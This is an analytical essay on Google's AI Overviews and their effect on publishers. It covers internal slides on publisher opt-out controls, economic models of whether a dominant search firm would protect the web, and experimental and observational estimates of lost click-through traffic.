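Google also had to decide how much control to give publishers over the use of their pages in AI answers. The best internal evidence is Google's *Search (incl SGE) Publisher Controls* (2024), a set of slides that became exhibit PXR0026 in the US government's search case. The first page is marked "Updated April 12, 2024", about a month before AI Overviews launched, though some reports date the slides to April 2023. According to Press Gazette, Chetna Bindra, a director of product management at Google, prepared them.

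The slides list six options, and a later slide recommends the second. Search Engine World's *Googles 5 Options* and Press Gazette give the labels Google's staff attached to most of the options.

| Option | What publishers could do | Status in the slides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use the existing controls, or leave the search index | "Likely unstable" |
| 2 | Use the existing controls, which Google would describe differently | Recommended |
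| 3 | Keep parts of a page out of indexing, training and display | "For discussion" |
| 4 | Keep content out of features that answer questions directly, while staying in ordinary results | "For discussion" |
| 5 | Keep content from appearing in SGE, though Google could still train on it | "For discussion" |
| 6 | Keep content out of the grounding of SGE answers | "Hard red line" |

Google's red line applied only to option 6, and three other options that would have given publishers new choices were open for discussion. News accounts have sometimes described the red line more broadly. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Thought On Six Options For Publishers Controlling AI* (2025) quotes Nate Hake, who wrote that Google had drawn it against giving publishers any choice. Option 6 seems to differ from the others because Google would have lost the use of the text. Under option 5, Google would have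 stopped showing a publisher's content in SGE but could still have trained on it, while under option 6 it could no longer have looked up the publisher's page to write an answer.

Google may have had at least two reasons for such a line. Bloomberg Law's *Google Decided Against Offering Publishers Options in AI Search* (2025) reports Google's conclusion that giving publishers a choice would make it too complicated to train AI models for search. A commercial reason is just as easy to imagine. If publishers could refuse grounding and keep their place in the search results, they would lose little by refusing. Many might do so, which would make Google's answers worse. The options slide doesn't show which reason mattered more.

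Option 2 relied on the "no snippet" setting, which site owners already used to stop Google from showing extracts of their pages. The setting also limited how much of a page Google could use for grounding, although Google had publicly described it as a control over display only. NDTV explains that it removes the extract under the site's ordinary search result too. A pool shop that used it to stay out of AI Overviews would therefore have given people less reason to click on its ordinary link.

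On the recommendation slide, the team also advised Google to update its documentation "silently", with no public announcement, and to make clear that the setting affected more than display. Staff should not say that the setting opted publishers out of training, because the team didn't want to explain the difference between training Gemini and training SGE. The team also recommended not saying that the setting opted publishers out of grounding, since grounding was "evolving into a space for monetization". According to a note, there might be flexibility on this point after a meeting. Google planned to publish the new wording before its developer conference in May.

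The phrase about monetization could mean several things. Google may have meant the ads it would soon place in AI answers. It may have meant selling access to grounding, since it announced a service that same week letting cloud customers ground their own AI systems in Google Search. Or it may have expected publishers to start charging for this use of their pages, which would have made it unwise to describe grounding as something they could withhold. Only the first reading concerns the advertising income in the profit sum.

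### Training after an opt-out

Testimony in the same court in May 2025 showed why the distinction between Gemini and SGE was awkward. At the hearing on remedies, Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, the company's AI research division, said that when publishers opted out of AI training, the choice applied to DeepMind's work on its models. He confirmed to a government lawyer that once the Search division had a Gemini model, it could train that model further on the same publishers' content, specifying that this training was for use in search.

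Many publishers had opted out. A document shown at the hearing indicated that excluding their content had cut one set of training data from 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to 80 billion. But Google still used these publishers' content to train the AI features most likely to take their visitors. To prevent that, they had to block Google's search crawler and lose their place in the results.

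Google was right not to say that "no snippet" opted publishers out of training, because that would have been misleading. But the team's stated reason for its advice in the slides was that it didn't want to get into the details, and publishers would have learned from those details how little their existing opt-out covered.

### What the slides can prove

In a statement to Bloomberg that NDTV reprinted, Google said that publishers had always controlled how their content was made available to it, that it had used AI models in Search for years, and that these models sent traffic to websites. It described the document as an early list of options that didn't reflect what was feasible or what the company had decided.

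The first part of this defense is narrowly true, because publishers could always leave the search index, though many couldn't afford to. The second part is somewhat persuasive for the list of options, but less so for the slide headed "Aligned product recommendation", which included assigned next steps and a deadline. Google then launched AI Overviews without a new control for publishers, as recommended on that slide.

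The exhibit proves that Google's product staff knew of ways to give publishers more control before the launch and recommended against offering any of them then. It also shows that expected future income affected what they were willing to tell publishers. It doesn't prove that income was the reason for the red line, because the comment about monetization concerns the wording of an announcement rather than the choice between options. The exhibit contains only three pages, and their stamped page numbers suggest a deck of at least 27. None of the three pages estimates how much advertising income or quality Google would lose under any option, or how much engineering time the option would take.

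A product team's slides also don't establish what the whole company thinks. Google's search and advertising managers argued in 2019 about how far to put revenue first, so its staff don't always agree on what is in its interest. The opt-out control that Google later built is better evidence of what was feasible, since it is close to the option its staff had ruled out.

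## When would a dominant company protect the websites it depends on?

Google's AI answers depend on other people's web pages, at least for recent information. If websites closed or went stale because nobody visited them, Google would have less material for its answers, and people would have less reason to search. So Google may have a selfish reason to help websites stay open and current. Economists developed this argument for other industries long before AI answers existed, and it is the best reason to doubt that a dominant firm will harm the open web.

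### The monopolist as steward

Farrell and Weiser (2003) argue in *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies* that the owner of a platform, such as an operating system or telephone network, collects the benefit when the applications that run on it improve. They call this ICE, short for internalization of complementary efficiencies.

Their example is a games console with no competitors. Competition among game makers gives each console owner games worth $100 more to them than the games cost. If the console maker took over the games market, that value would fall to $70, and people would pay $30 less for the console. If the takeover earned the console maker $20 per owner, it would be $10 worse off on every console. It would gain only if the takeover earned it more than $30 per owner, which in this simple example would mean that the takeover had increased the total value of consoles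 and games.

The same reasoning applies to a company that makes some applications itself. If the console maker could raise the value of the games from $100 to $105 by adding its own, it could charge $5 more for the console, and everyone would be at least as well off. If the argument holds for search, Google will write its own answers only where users gain more from them than they lose from the damage to websites.

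This argument concerns the total value of the complements, so it doesn't show that a dominant company would protect any particular website. If ten licensed newspaper archives and Google's own text served users better than the open web does, even a good steward would let the retired chemist's page on pool water disappear.

Farrell and Weiser find the argument from internalizing complementary efficiencies (ICE) often persuasive, but they list eight exceptions in which a monopolist shuts out or weakens complementary products even though this reduces total value. They see no comparable reasons for a monopolist to be too open, so they expect that when it errs, it will usually be too closed.

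### Testing the exceptions on search

The most important exception for search concerns prices. Farrell and Weiser call it Baxter's Law, after the US official who championed the breakup of AT&T's telephone monopoly. Regulators capped what AT&T could charge for a phone line. Overpricing telephones made lines less attractive, but AT&T lost little because the cap already kept line prices below what customers would have paid, and it profited from the telephones.

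Google charges users nothing, so a worse web can't force it to cut its price. It loses only the ad revenue from searches that people stop making. Google's 2020 study of what worse results would cost it suggests that this loss is small. The comparison with AT&T isn't exact, because ads also act as a price for users, and Google can show more of them when people value search more. The study also predates ChatGPT. It is still direct evidence that Google bears only a small part of the harm when search gets worse.

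Bargaining problems also fit Google's relationship with websites. A platform may threaten to shut out a supplier who won't license its work cheaply. The supplier gives in because the work already exists and a poor deal is better than none, but other people see what happened and invent less. For years, a website that wanted to stay in Google's index had to accept most AI uses of its pages. The pool shop's existing page stayed online, but the owner had less reason to write another. Farrell and Weiser suggest that such problems may correct themselves, because a platform that wants more from its suppliers can promise them better terms. Google would struggle to make such a promise believable, since it can redesign its results page whenever it likes.

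Another exception applies when people also use the complement without the platform. Suppose a beach resort has one hotel and one independent restaurant. If the hotel drives the restaurant out of business and raises the price of meals, its guests will pay less for rooms, but day-trippers, who don't rent rooms, will pay it more for meals. This strategy works best when the complement is cheaper to supply on a large scale. Many readers reach websites without Google, as the CMA's figures for news publishers show, and an AI system is expensive to build but much cheaper to use for each additional answer. If websites weaken, some of their regular readers may start asking Google instead.

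A monopolist may also fear that a complement will help a rival. Netscape's browser ran on Microsoft's Windows, but it could have become a base for programs that didn't need Windows, and Microsoft set out to undermine it. Flight and shopping sites pose a similar threat to Google, because people can start their search there. The pool shop doesn't pose that threat, but OpenAI can use its page as easily as Google can, so a healthy open web makes it cheaper to compete with Google. That gives Google some reason to prefer content its rivals can't get, though it needs the open pages as well.

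Price discrimination, or charging customers different prices, applies less well to Google. Cable companies had reason to resist video streaming because it threatened their large markups on premium channels. Google might similarly want to keep people with valuable commercial questions on its own page. But its ad auction was already charging pool-vacuum makers more than sellers of cheaper products before Google wrote any answers.

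The law can create two exceptions. A firm may refuse to open its platform because courts would make it hard to close again. Farrell and Weiser imagine a firm that can earn $10 per customer by monopolizing applications, while openness is worth either $6 or $12, with equal odds. Staying open permanently is worth $9 on average, so the firm never opens. If it could open as an experiment and close again only in the $6 case, it would earn $11 on average once it had learned what openness was worth. A firm may also fear that a concession in one market will set a precedent in another. Google could have both worries about paying publishers. Singh and Scott Morton already use other companies' licenses as evidence that AI use of web pages is a separate trade, and a license from Google would strengthen their case.

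The remaining exception is incompetence. Managers may not understand how much their company gains from outside suppliers, or may dislike helping outsiders compete with an in-house product. Any company could have such managers, so this exception can explain almost any decision afterwards but predicts little unless we know the managers involved.

By these tests, Google has a real interest in the web's health, but a weaker one than the console maker has in good games. Its interest is weaker mainly because search is free and websites have little bargaining power.

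### Search that depends on advertisers

Google's founders gave an early reason for pessimism. In an appendix to *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), which describes the Stanford prototype of Google, Brin and Page warned that a search engine funded by ads would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers" and against its users' needs.

The top result for "cellular phone" in Sergey Brin and Larry Page's prototype search engine was a study of how phones distract drivers. They thought a search engine that sold phone ads would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. They had also noticed that a major search engine didn't return a large airline's home page when people searched for its name. The airline had bought an expensive ad for that search, which it wouldn't have needed if the ordinary results had worked. They argued that better results generally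 leave users needing fewer ads. They allowed that some advertisers would always pay, for example to persuade people to switch products, but they still wanted a competitive search engine that was transparent and run by academics.

The airline example illustrates how advertising can hurt a website, though Brin and Page offered it as an anecdote and had a rival search engine to promote. *Integration and Search Engine Bias* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2014) models a related worry formally. In the model, one search engine sends each user to one of two publishers, and users can't find either publisher without it. Each user's tastes suit one publisher better than the other. All three sites earn their revenue from ads, which users dislike but can't count before visiting a site. Most importantly, advertisers treat ads beside search results and ads on a publisher's page as partial substitutes, so a company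 that can reach someone on a newspaper's site will pay less to reach the same person on the search engine.

In this model, the search engine steers users away from the publisher whose ads compete more with its own, even if it owns neither publisher. If the two publishers are identical, or if advertisers don't see search ads and publisher ads as substitutes, it sends every user to the right publisher. The bias therefore comes from competition between the search engine's ads and the publishers' ads, not from advertising alone.

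De Cornière and Taylor then consider a search engine that takes a share of one publisher's ad income, as Google does through its advertising technology. This gives the search engine a reason to favor that publisher, but it also makes every user worth more to the search engine, which is a reason to give better results. If the search engine earns about the same per visit from both publishers, it has almost no reason to favor either one, and results improve. Google's income from ads on other sites is now small compared with its income from search, so this protection has probably weakened.

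An AI answer most resembles the case in which the search engine owns a publisher outright. The search engine then shows fewer ads on that publisher's site to avoid undercutting the price of its search ads. If its publisher and the independent one are otherwise identical and offer the same content, it sends all traffic to its own site, and users are better off because they see fewer ads. An AI Overview about green pools offers much the same content as the shop's page and sits on Google's own site, so the model predicts that the shop will lose its visitors and that users won't mind.

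But the publishers' content is fixed in this model, so the independent publisher's content stays just as good even after it loses every visitor. The search engine's own publisher also doesn't depend on that content for material. Google's answer, however, draws on the shop's page and its competitors' pages, so the users' gain may not last if those pages get worse.

Burguet, Caminal and Ellman (2017) point out that bias between sites Google doesn't own is also hard to detect. They build a model that includes Google's display advertising, partly to show where to look for such bias.

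*Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026) gives Brin and Page more direct support. It models a platform that chooses the quality of its content and can earn money from both the content and the ads. Higher quality earns the platform more when it charges for content. As income per ad rises, the platform prefers to reach everyone and invests less in quality. In one worked example, once ad income passes about 0.37 in the model's units, the platform cuts quality to zero and gives the content away. If supplying the content also costs money, quality first rises with ad income and then falls. The result concerns content that the platform itself pays to improve, so it applies more directly to Google's answers than to other people's websites.

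### A web that several companies use up

Predicting whether a company will restrain itself requires weighing what it gains today against what it loses later. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) describes how the later loss could occur, since sites with fewer visits have less reason to create and maintain the content that AI search relies on. The study raises this possibility but doesn't measure it.

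In a small model, a company can either link to websites or answer the question itself. Answering earns it an extra amount g now. In every later period, it costs the whole AI search industry an amount l, because the web has become a little poorer. The industry has n equal companies, and each bears an equal share of the loss. A company values a dollar next period at d dollars today, where d is between 0 and 1, so a dollar in every later period is worth d + d² + d³ and so on, which adds up to d/(1 − d). The company answers if

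**g > (l/n) × d/(1 − d)**

Suppose g and l are both 10 and d is 0.7. The total later loss is worth 23.3 today. A monopolist would bear all of it to gain 10, so it keeps linking. With five equal companies, each bears only 4.7 of the loss its own answers cause, so each answers users directly instead of linking. But each also bears a fifth of the loss that the other four cause. If the losses simply add up, every company gains 10 and loses 23.3, which leaves it 13.3 worse off than if all five had kept linking. This is a tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a resource ruin it because each bears only part of the loss they cause. With these numbers, two equal companies would still keep linking, but three would not.

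The result holds even if small companies gain less than large ones. If a company with a fifth of the searches gains a fifth as much and does a fifth as much damage, both sides of the comparison shrink by the same factor.

When companies differ in size, each company's share of the loss replaces 1/n. If Google bears 70% of the loss, in line with the lowest estimate of its share of UK search and assistant queries, it loses 16.3 and keeps linking to websites. A rival that bears 5% loses 1.2 and answers queries directly. Concentration can therefore help the web, and splitting Google into several competing search companies could harm it.

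*Selective Response Strategies for GenAI* (2025) develops the single-company case further. It models an AI service that competes with a forum where people answer each other's questions. If the service declines to answer some questions, people take them to the forum and write new material, which the service can later use for training. This can raise the service's long-run revenue and also benefit users. The paper suggests that several competing AI services might all answer every question, because any that held back would lose users to the others, but it leaves that case to future research.

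A monopolist's restraint can also fail easily in the small model. If the damage takes three extra periods to appear, the later loss is worth only 8 today, and even the monopolist answers. Google would notice within days if fresh news disappeared, but it might take years to notice that nobody was writing new advice about green pools, because the old advice still works. So this kind of self-interest, if it protects anything, should protect news better than how-to pages.

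l includes only what the AI companies lose. The loss to a reader who misses a page, or to a shop owner who gives up writing, doesn't count unless it reduces Google's income. A monopolist may therefore do a lot of harm while acting in its own financial interest.

### Fear of losing the market

A company cares less about next year's websites if it may not be in the business next year. The factor d therefore combines how much the company values later money with its chance of keeping its position. Suppose a monopolist values a certain dollar next year at 95 cents today and sees a 74% chance of keeping its market for another year. Then d is 0.95 × 0.74, or about 0.7. If a strong rival appears and the chance falls to 50%, d falls to 0.475. The later loss is then worth about 9, less than the gain of 10, so the monopolist starts answering.

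In this model, market power alone does not predict whether a company will harm websites. Before ChatGPT, Google had gone many years without a serious challenge in search. A company that secure can look after its suppliers, even if it has the power to treat them badly. ChatGPT made Google's position less secure, and in the model that alone could end Google's restraint while it still held most of the market. A dominant company that fears replacement may be worse for websites than either a secure monopoly or rivals that agree to hold back.

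A monopolist can gain less from an invention than a newcomer would, because the new product replaces profits the monopolist already has. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this in 1962, and economists call it the replacement effect. In the earlier invented example, ads on the results page earn Google $30 per 1,000 ordinary searches and $24 per 1,000 AI Mode searches. Before other costs, a newcomer that launched AI Mode would gain $24 per 1,000 searches, while Google would lose $6.

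A monopolist may therefore hold back a new product, which incidentally protects websites. That protection ends when a rival launches the product. If a user would otherwise leave for ChatGPT, Google has to choose between earning $24 and earning nothing. Google's delay in releasing LaMDA and its rush after ChatGPT's release are consistent with the replacement effect, although concern about wrong answers could also explain the delay.

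Farrell and Weiser's argument would also have predicted caution before ChatGPT, so we can't tell from the delay whether Google was protecting websites or its own profits. The new product's design is better evidence. Google's product staff recommended launching without any new control for publishers, though a company that cared about the health of its suppliers would have had reason to build in some help for them, even in a hurry.

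### What the newer models prove

*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) shows that payment, which many people suggest as the remedy for websites that lose visitors, can reduce demand for the creators' own work.

The paper models a marketplace like Shutterstock, which sells photographs. A customer can buy a picture from one of two creators, whose styles suit different tastes, or ask the platform's AI for one that matches the customer's taste exactly. The platform sets one price for both creators' work and another for the AI's. The AI gets better if it trains on both creators' work. A creator who can't cover her costs leaves, and the AI can no longer train on her work.

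One set of rules requires anyone who sells on the platform to allow training without payment. The other lets creators refuse, and splits part of the AI's income equally among those who agree. The table uses the paper's formulas and example settings, in which creators receive 30% of the income from their own sales and, if the platform pays for training, also share 30% of the AI's income.

| What customers choose | Before AI | AI, no payment for training | AI, payment for training |
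|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-quality creator | 42.5% | 34.9% | 7.5% |
| Lower-quality creator | 12.5% | 4.9% | 0% |
| The platform's AI | – | 60.2% | 92.5% |
| Nothing from the platform | 45% | 0% | 0% |

The AI is equally good and costs the same in the last two columns. If the platform doesn't pay for training data, it has to leave the lower-quality creator enough sales to cover her costs or lose her data, so it keeps the price of creators' work low. If it does pay, her share of the AI's income covers her costs, so the platform can raise the price of creators' work and move customers to its AI. She then sells nothing but still supplies training data.

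Both creators earn more when the platform pays. The total benefit also rises because more customers get exactly what they want, but customers lose out because creators' work costs more. In the table's example, the platform's profit also falls by about 9%, so it wouldn't pay voluntarily. Luo and colleagues find that the extra displacement still occurs if the AI is somewhat hard to direct, but if it is hard enough to direct, the lower-quality creator regains some customers.

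Only half of this result carries over to search. In the model, unpaid creators keep their customers because losing either creator would hurt the platform. Losing one pool shop would hardly affect Google, so unpaid websites lack that protection. The finding about payment carries over better. Payment can keep a site supplying text after its readers have gone, which helps a business that wants income but does little for the chemist who wants readers.

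*Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (2025) helps explain why withholding content is a weak threat. In its model, creators decide how much to share with an AI that competes with them for users. Sharing everything becomes more attractive to each creator if the AI already has other data, probably because the AI will compete with them whether or not they share.

*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) comes closer to the steward argument. It considers a platform where creators can make something by hand at a cost or use an AI that produces a random item for free, and the platform can't tell which they did. If the platform does nothing, AI produces too much content on some topics and too little on niche ones, so people engage less and the platform earns less. By paying some creators, the platform can get more valuable handmade work and raise its own profit.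 This platform earns money when people engage with creators' content on its own site. Google earns much of its money before anyone reaches a website, so it has less to gain from such payments.

Citations might replace some of what websites lose. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) models publishers who rewrite their pages to win citations in AI answers, even if that means moving away from what they originally wanted to say. If the system gives all the credit to the page closest to its answer, publishers may never stop rewriting, because a tiny change to one page can shift all the credit to another publisher. The paper proves that a narrow family of simpler rules leads to a stable outcome, but in its simulations stable rules weren't always the best for publishers and users. The model fixes the total amount of credit and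 assumes publishers never quit, so it can't show whether citations make up for lost visits.

Earning money from subscriptions instead of ads does not necessarily protect websites either. In *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) study an AI answer service that can show ads or stay ad-free to attract paying subscribers. They prove that the service should show ads only when the immediate income exceeds the long-run value of an ad-free answer. Valuable subscriptions therefore lead to fewer ads, but users get a complete answer with or without ads, so removing the ads gives them no more need to visit a website.

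### Conditions that can be checked

Google meets some of the conditions for protecting websites and some of those for harming them. It would bear most of the loss from a poorer web, which gives it a reason for restraint. But search is free, damage to the web is slow, chatbots compete with Google, and individual websites are in a weak position, all of which make harm more likely. The formal models suggest what to look for, but they can't settle which set of conditions is stronger because nobody has measured how much Google's income would fall if the web declined.

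| Condition | Theory predicts protection if | Theory predicts harm if | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the later loss | One company bears most of it | Many companies each bear a little | Each company's share of search and assistant queries |
| Security of the company's position | It expects to keep its users for years | It expects a rival to replace it | Its internal forecasts of users lost to rivals |
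| Speed of the damage | Answers soon get worse when sites stop publishing | Old pages and trained models remain good enough | Accuracy of answers on topics where sites have closed |
| Users' response to quality | People search less when results get worse | People keep searching anyway | Changes in searches and ad income when the company tests worse results |
| Income from visits to websites | The company earns about as much from a visit as from keeping the user | It earns almost everything on its own pages | Ad income per visit to outside sites, compared with income per search |
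| Rival products | Nobody else offers AI answers | Rivals already offer them | Launch dates before and after rivals' launches |
| Websites' bargaining position | Enough sites can refuse together to make answers worse | The company can replace any site that refuses | Better terms after a group of sites withdraws |
| Form of payment | Sites earn more when users visit them | Sites earn the same with or without visitors | Click rates before and after payments begin |

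## How much traffic do AI answers take from websites?

In September 2025, Judge Mehta refused to make Google offer publishers an opt-out from its AI features. He reasoned that no publisher had testified and that "there can be no cure without evidence to support it" (quoted in Radsch 2026, *No Cure Without Evidence*). Publishers had figures by then, some of them alarming, but most compared traffic before and after the arrival of Google's AI Overviews, when much else was also changing. Researchers have since run two randomized experiments, with fairly similar results.

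### Hiding the Overviews

Agarwal and Sen recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, on a desktop computer. The study's registration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), lists a planned sample of about 1,500 people, but 1,065 took part, for two weeks each, between 7 January and 10 February 2026.

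Each participant installed a browser extension that assigned them to a group at random. For 396 people, it only recorded what they did. For another 374, it removed every AI Overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched. Over 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure whether anything had changed, so they had little reason to behave differently because of the experiment.

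The table gives the results from the April draft for those two groups.

| Average per search | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches for which Google produced an Overview (about 42%)** | | |
| Organic clicks | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Chance of no organic click | 72% | 54% |
| Ad clicks | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| **Searches without an Overview (about 58%)** | | |
| Organic clicks | 0.63 | 0.66 |
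| Chance of no organic click | 50% | 47% |
| Ad clicks | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Overviews cut organic clicks by 38%, from 0.61 to 0.38 per search. The lower half of the table is a check on the method, using pages the extension did not change. The two groups should have behaved alike on those pages, and they very nearly did.

Agarwal and Sen revised the paper in June. According to PPC Land, the new version covers 68,089 searches instead of 70,132 and reports that organic clicks fell 39.8%, from 0.62 to 0.37 per search. Agarwal and Sen also sorted the searches by purpose. Informational searches, such as the one about the green pool, made up 71% of the total and lost about 0.26 clicks each. Searches for a particular website, or for something to buy, showed no clear loss, but there were fewer of them, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

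Almost all of the loss came from Overviews at the top of the page, where Google puts more than four in five of them. The first ordinary result under such an Overview got 0.12 clicks per search, compared with 0.23 when the extension hid the Overview. A site ranked first would therefore lose about half its clicks from these searches. Overviews further down the page had no measurable effect. Moving Overviews down might not give websites their visitors back, though, because Google decides where each one goes and may use the lower positions for questions that people would click through on anyway.

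The links inside Overviews did little to make up for this. Agarwal and Sen report that they drew about 8% of all clicks.

### From one search to all of them

The 38% loss applies only to searches with an Overview, so the loss across all searches is smaller. On the April figures, 42 of every 100 searches produce an Overview, and each of those loses an average of 0.23 clicks, for a total loss of about 10 clicks. Without Overviews, the same 100 searches would have produced about 62 organic clicks, so websites as a whole lose roughly 16% of their clicks from Google.

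Counting by person gives a somewhat lower figure, 13%. Over two weeks, people who saw Overviews made 7.6 fewer clicks on the affected searches than people who didn't, out of about 59 organic clicks in all. This count weights light and heavy users equally and excludes people who dropped out early.

Google replies that people search more when they have Overviews. To make up for a 16% loss, they would have to search about 19% more. Participants who saw Overviews made 98 searches on average, about 5% more than the 93 made by those who didn't, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

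The loss should grow as Google shows more Overviews. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) cites an estimate by the analytics company Similarweb that Overviews appeared on 43% of US searches by July 2026, up from 15% a year earlier. If the share reached 60% and each affected search still lost 0.23 clicks, websites would lose about 14 clicks per 100 searches. The loss per affected search might change, though, because Google presumably began with the questions that a short summary answers best.

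### How far the result carries

No one in this experiment used a phone. The loss of traffic could be larger on phones, where an Overview fills more of the screen, but that is a guess. The participants were also paid, and they were Americans who used the web fairly heavily.

The experiment was also short. In *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, an interview with Seufert, Sen said that the researchers swapped the two groups after the main experiment and got consistent results. He thought the effect could still shrink in the long run if people learn to scroll past Overviews, or grow if Google leads them on to something more like AI Mode.

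Users reported being just as satisfied without Overviews, and both groups rated Google Search at about 4 out of 5. But they answered the survey at the end of the two weeks, and Agarwal told Seufert that people may not remember small gains in convenience by then. Overviews may therefore still save people a little time. A large benefit is unlikely, because the same questions picked up strong dissatisfaction in the AI Mode group, whose average rating was 2.9.

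The AI Mode group made 0.36 organic clicks per search, compared with 0.52 for people using ordinary Google with Overviews. So many people left the AI Mode group that Agarwal and Sen treat the comparison as exploratory. Those who stayed probably liked AI Mode more than those who left, and may have been more willing to accept its answers without clicking. But the researchers counted a whole conversation as one search, which tends to inflate clicks per search.

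A second experiment gives better evidence on AI Mode. Wang, Gleason and colleagues ran it with 1,100 people and published it in August 2026. *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"* (Lazuk, 2026) summarizes the results. Removing both Overviews and AI Mode raised the share of searches that led to a website by 8.8 percentage points, close to the 10 points Agarwal and Sen found. Giving people only AI Mode lowered the share by 18.8 points. It also lowered their trust and satisfaction, and increased their use of other search engines by 11.2 points. People who choose AI Mode for a long question may behave quite differently from people who are made to use it.

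### Wikipedia in several languages

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, compares search visits to English Wikipedia articles with visits to the German and French articles on the same subjects. The researchers couldn't hide Overviews from anyone, so they relied on Google having launched the feature in the United States in May 2024, months before it reached most other countries. English Wikipedia has many American readers, while the German and French editions have few. If Overviews take visits away, search visits to the English articles should have fallen after the launch relative to the other two editions. This is a difference-in-differences design. If English visits fell by 8% and German visits by 3%, for example, the method would attribute the gap of about 5 points to Overviews.

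The study matched about half a million English articles with German ones, and a similar number with French ones. Search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and by 4.82% relative to the French ones, or about 100 million visits a month.

An earlier draft put the loss at about 15%, and *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) repeats that number. The draft compared absolute page views for English articles with those for Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese ones. Before Overviews, English articles averaged 1,458 views a day and Japanese articles 262. If both had lost 10% for some unrelated reason, the English articles would have lost 146 daily views each and the Japanese ones 26, and the method would have attributed the difference to Overviews. In percentage terms, the draft's averages show that English views fell by 17%, less than Indonesian (27%) or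 Hindi (38%). The revised study compares proportional changes and counts only visits directly from search engines, so its lower estimate is much more believable.

The study still has weaknesses. The estimated loss was 16.5% when the researchers used Japanese articles as the comparison, but they treat that as evidence of the direction only, because the Japanese edition has a very different readership and the comparison covers a shorter period. The method also assumes that traffic to the language editions would have kept moving together without AI Overviews. The result stays clearly below zero if they drifted apart after the launch by up to 40% of the largest change seen beforehand for German, or 35% for French, which isn't a wide margin. The estimate would also include any traffic lost because Americans took to chatbots sooner than Germans did. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And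 Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) notes that Google objects to how the study measures referrals.

A 5% loss for Wikipedia is compatible with a 38% loss in the experiment because the Wikipedia figure is an average that includes readers worldwide and searches that produced no Overview. If 40% of search visits to English Wikipedia came from the United States, 30% of those came from searches that now had an Overview, and Overviews cut those visits by 40%, the overall loss would be 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 4.8%. The first two inputs are plausible guesses.

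### Why other figures are larger

The Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* that people clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the Overview on only 1% of visits.

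Pew's researchers say they can't show that Overviews caused the difference. Google produces Overviews more often for long searches and questions, and people might click less on those anyway. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for each search's wording and each person's habits. The experiment also suggests that the type of search has only a small effect, because with Overviews hidden, people clicked almost as often on searches that would have had one (0.61) as on other searches (0.66).

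Pew collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the original searches, so some pages may have gained or lost an AI Overview in between. According to PPC Land, Google dismissed the study as having "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset".

Search-marketing companies have published larger losses. PPC Land reports that Ahrefs found 34.5% fewer clicks for top-ranking pages in April 2025 and 58% fewer in February 2026. Overviews reduce clicks most for the top result, so these figures should exceed the average for the whole page. Seer Interactive followed 42 client organizations from June 2024 to September 2025 and found that the click rate on searches with Overviews fell by 61% for organic results and 68% for ads. The experiment found no change in ad clicks, which suggests that something besides Overviews contributed to the declines Seer measured over time.

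Figures for whole websites vary even more. *Google Search referrals to the web have plummeted* gives data from Chartbeat, a company that measures audiences for publishers. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* cites a survey by Digital Content Next, an American trade body. The Professional Publishers Association (PPA) gave the CMA evidence about its magazine members, Digiday reports. According to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, also wrote to the CMA. The figure for Business Insider's loss is from UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*.

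| Who reported it | What fell | By how much | Why it differs from the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartbeat | Visits from Google Search, 2024 to 2025 | 34% | Includes every cause of lower search traffic |
| Digital Content Next | Visits from Google Search, over eight weeks in mid-2025 | 10% (median) | Short period, large publishers |
| PPA | Clicks per listing shown, at stable rankings | 10–25% at many brands | Removes changes in ranking but not in what people search for |
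| DMG Media | Clicks per listing shown, 2025 | Up to 89% | A worst case, not an average |
| Business Insider | Organic search visits, April 2022 to April 2025 | 55% | Overviews launched two years into the period |

If every search that led to a site produced an Overview, and each Overview reduced visits by the average amount, the site would lose about 40% of its search visits. A larger loss would mean that the site's subjects are unusually easy to summarize or that the loss has another cause. There are plenty of other causes. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) finds that direct visits to news sites, which don't pass through a results page, also fell after May 2024. Google also changed its ranking system in August 2024.

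Chartbeat reported that traffic fell 60% for small publishers and 22% for large ones. Accounts disagree about the period of the 60% fall. One describes it as a year-over-year change, while Kalau (2026), in *A 2026 study of search behavior*, says it took two years, which would mean about 37% a year. Small publishers may well have lost more, perhaps because they have more how-to pages and fewer readers who know them by name, but the data don't separate the effect of AI Overviews from that of changes in ranking.

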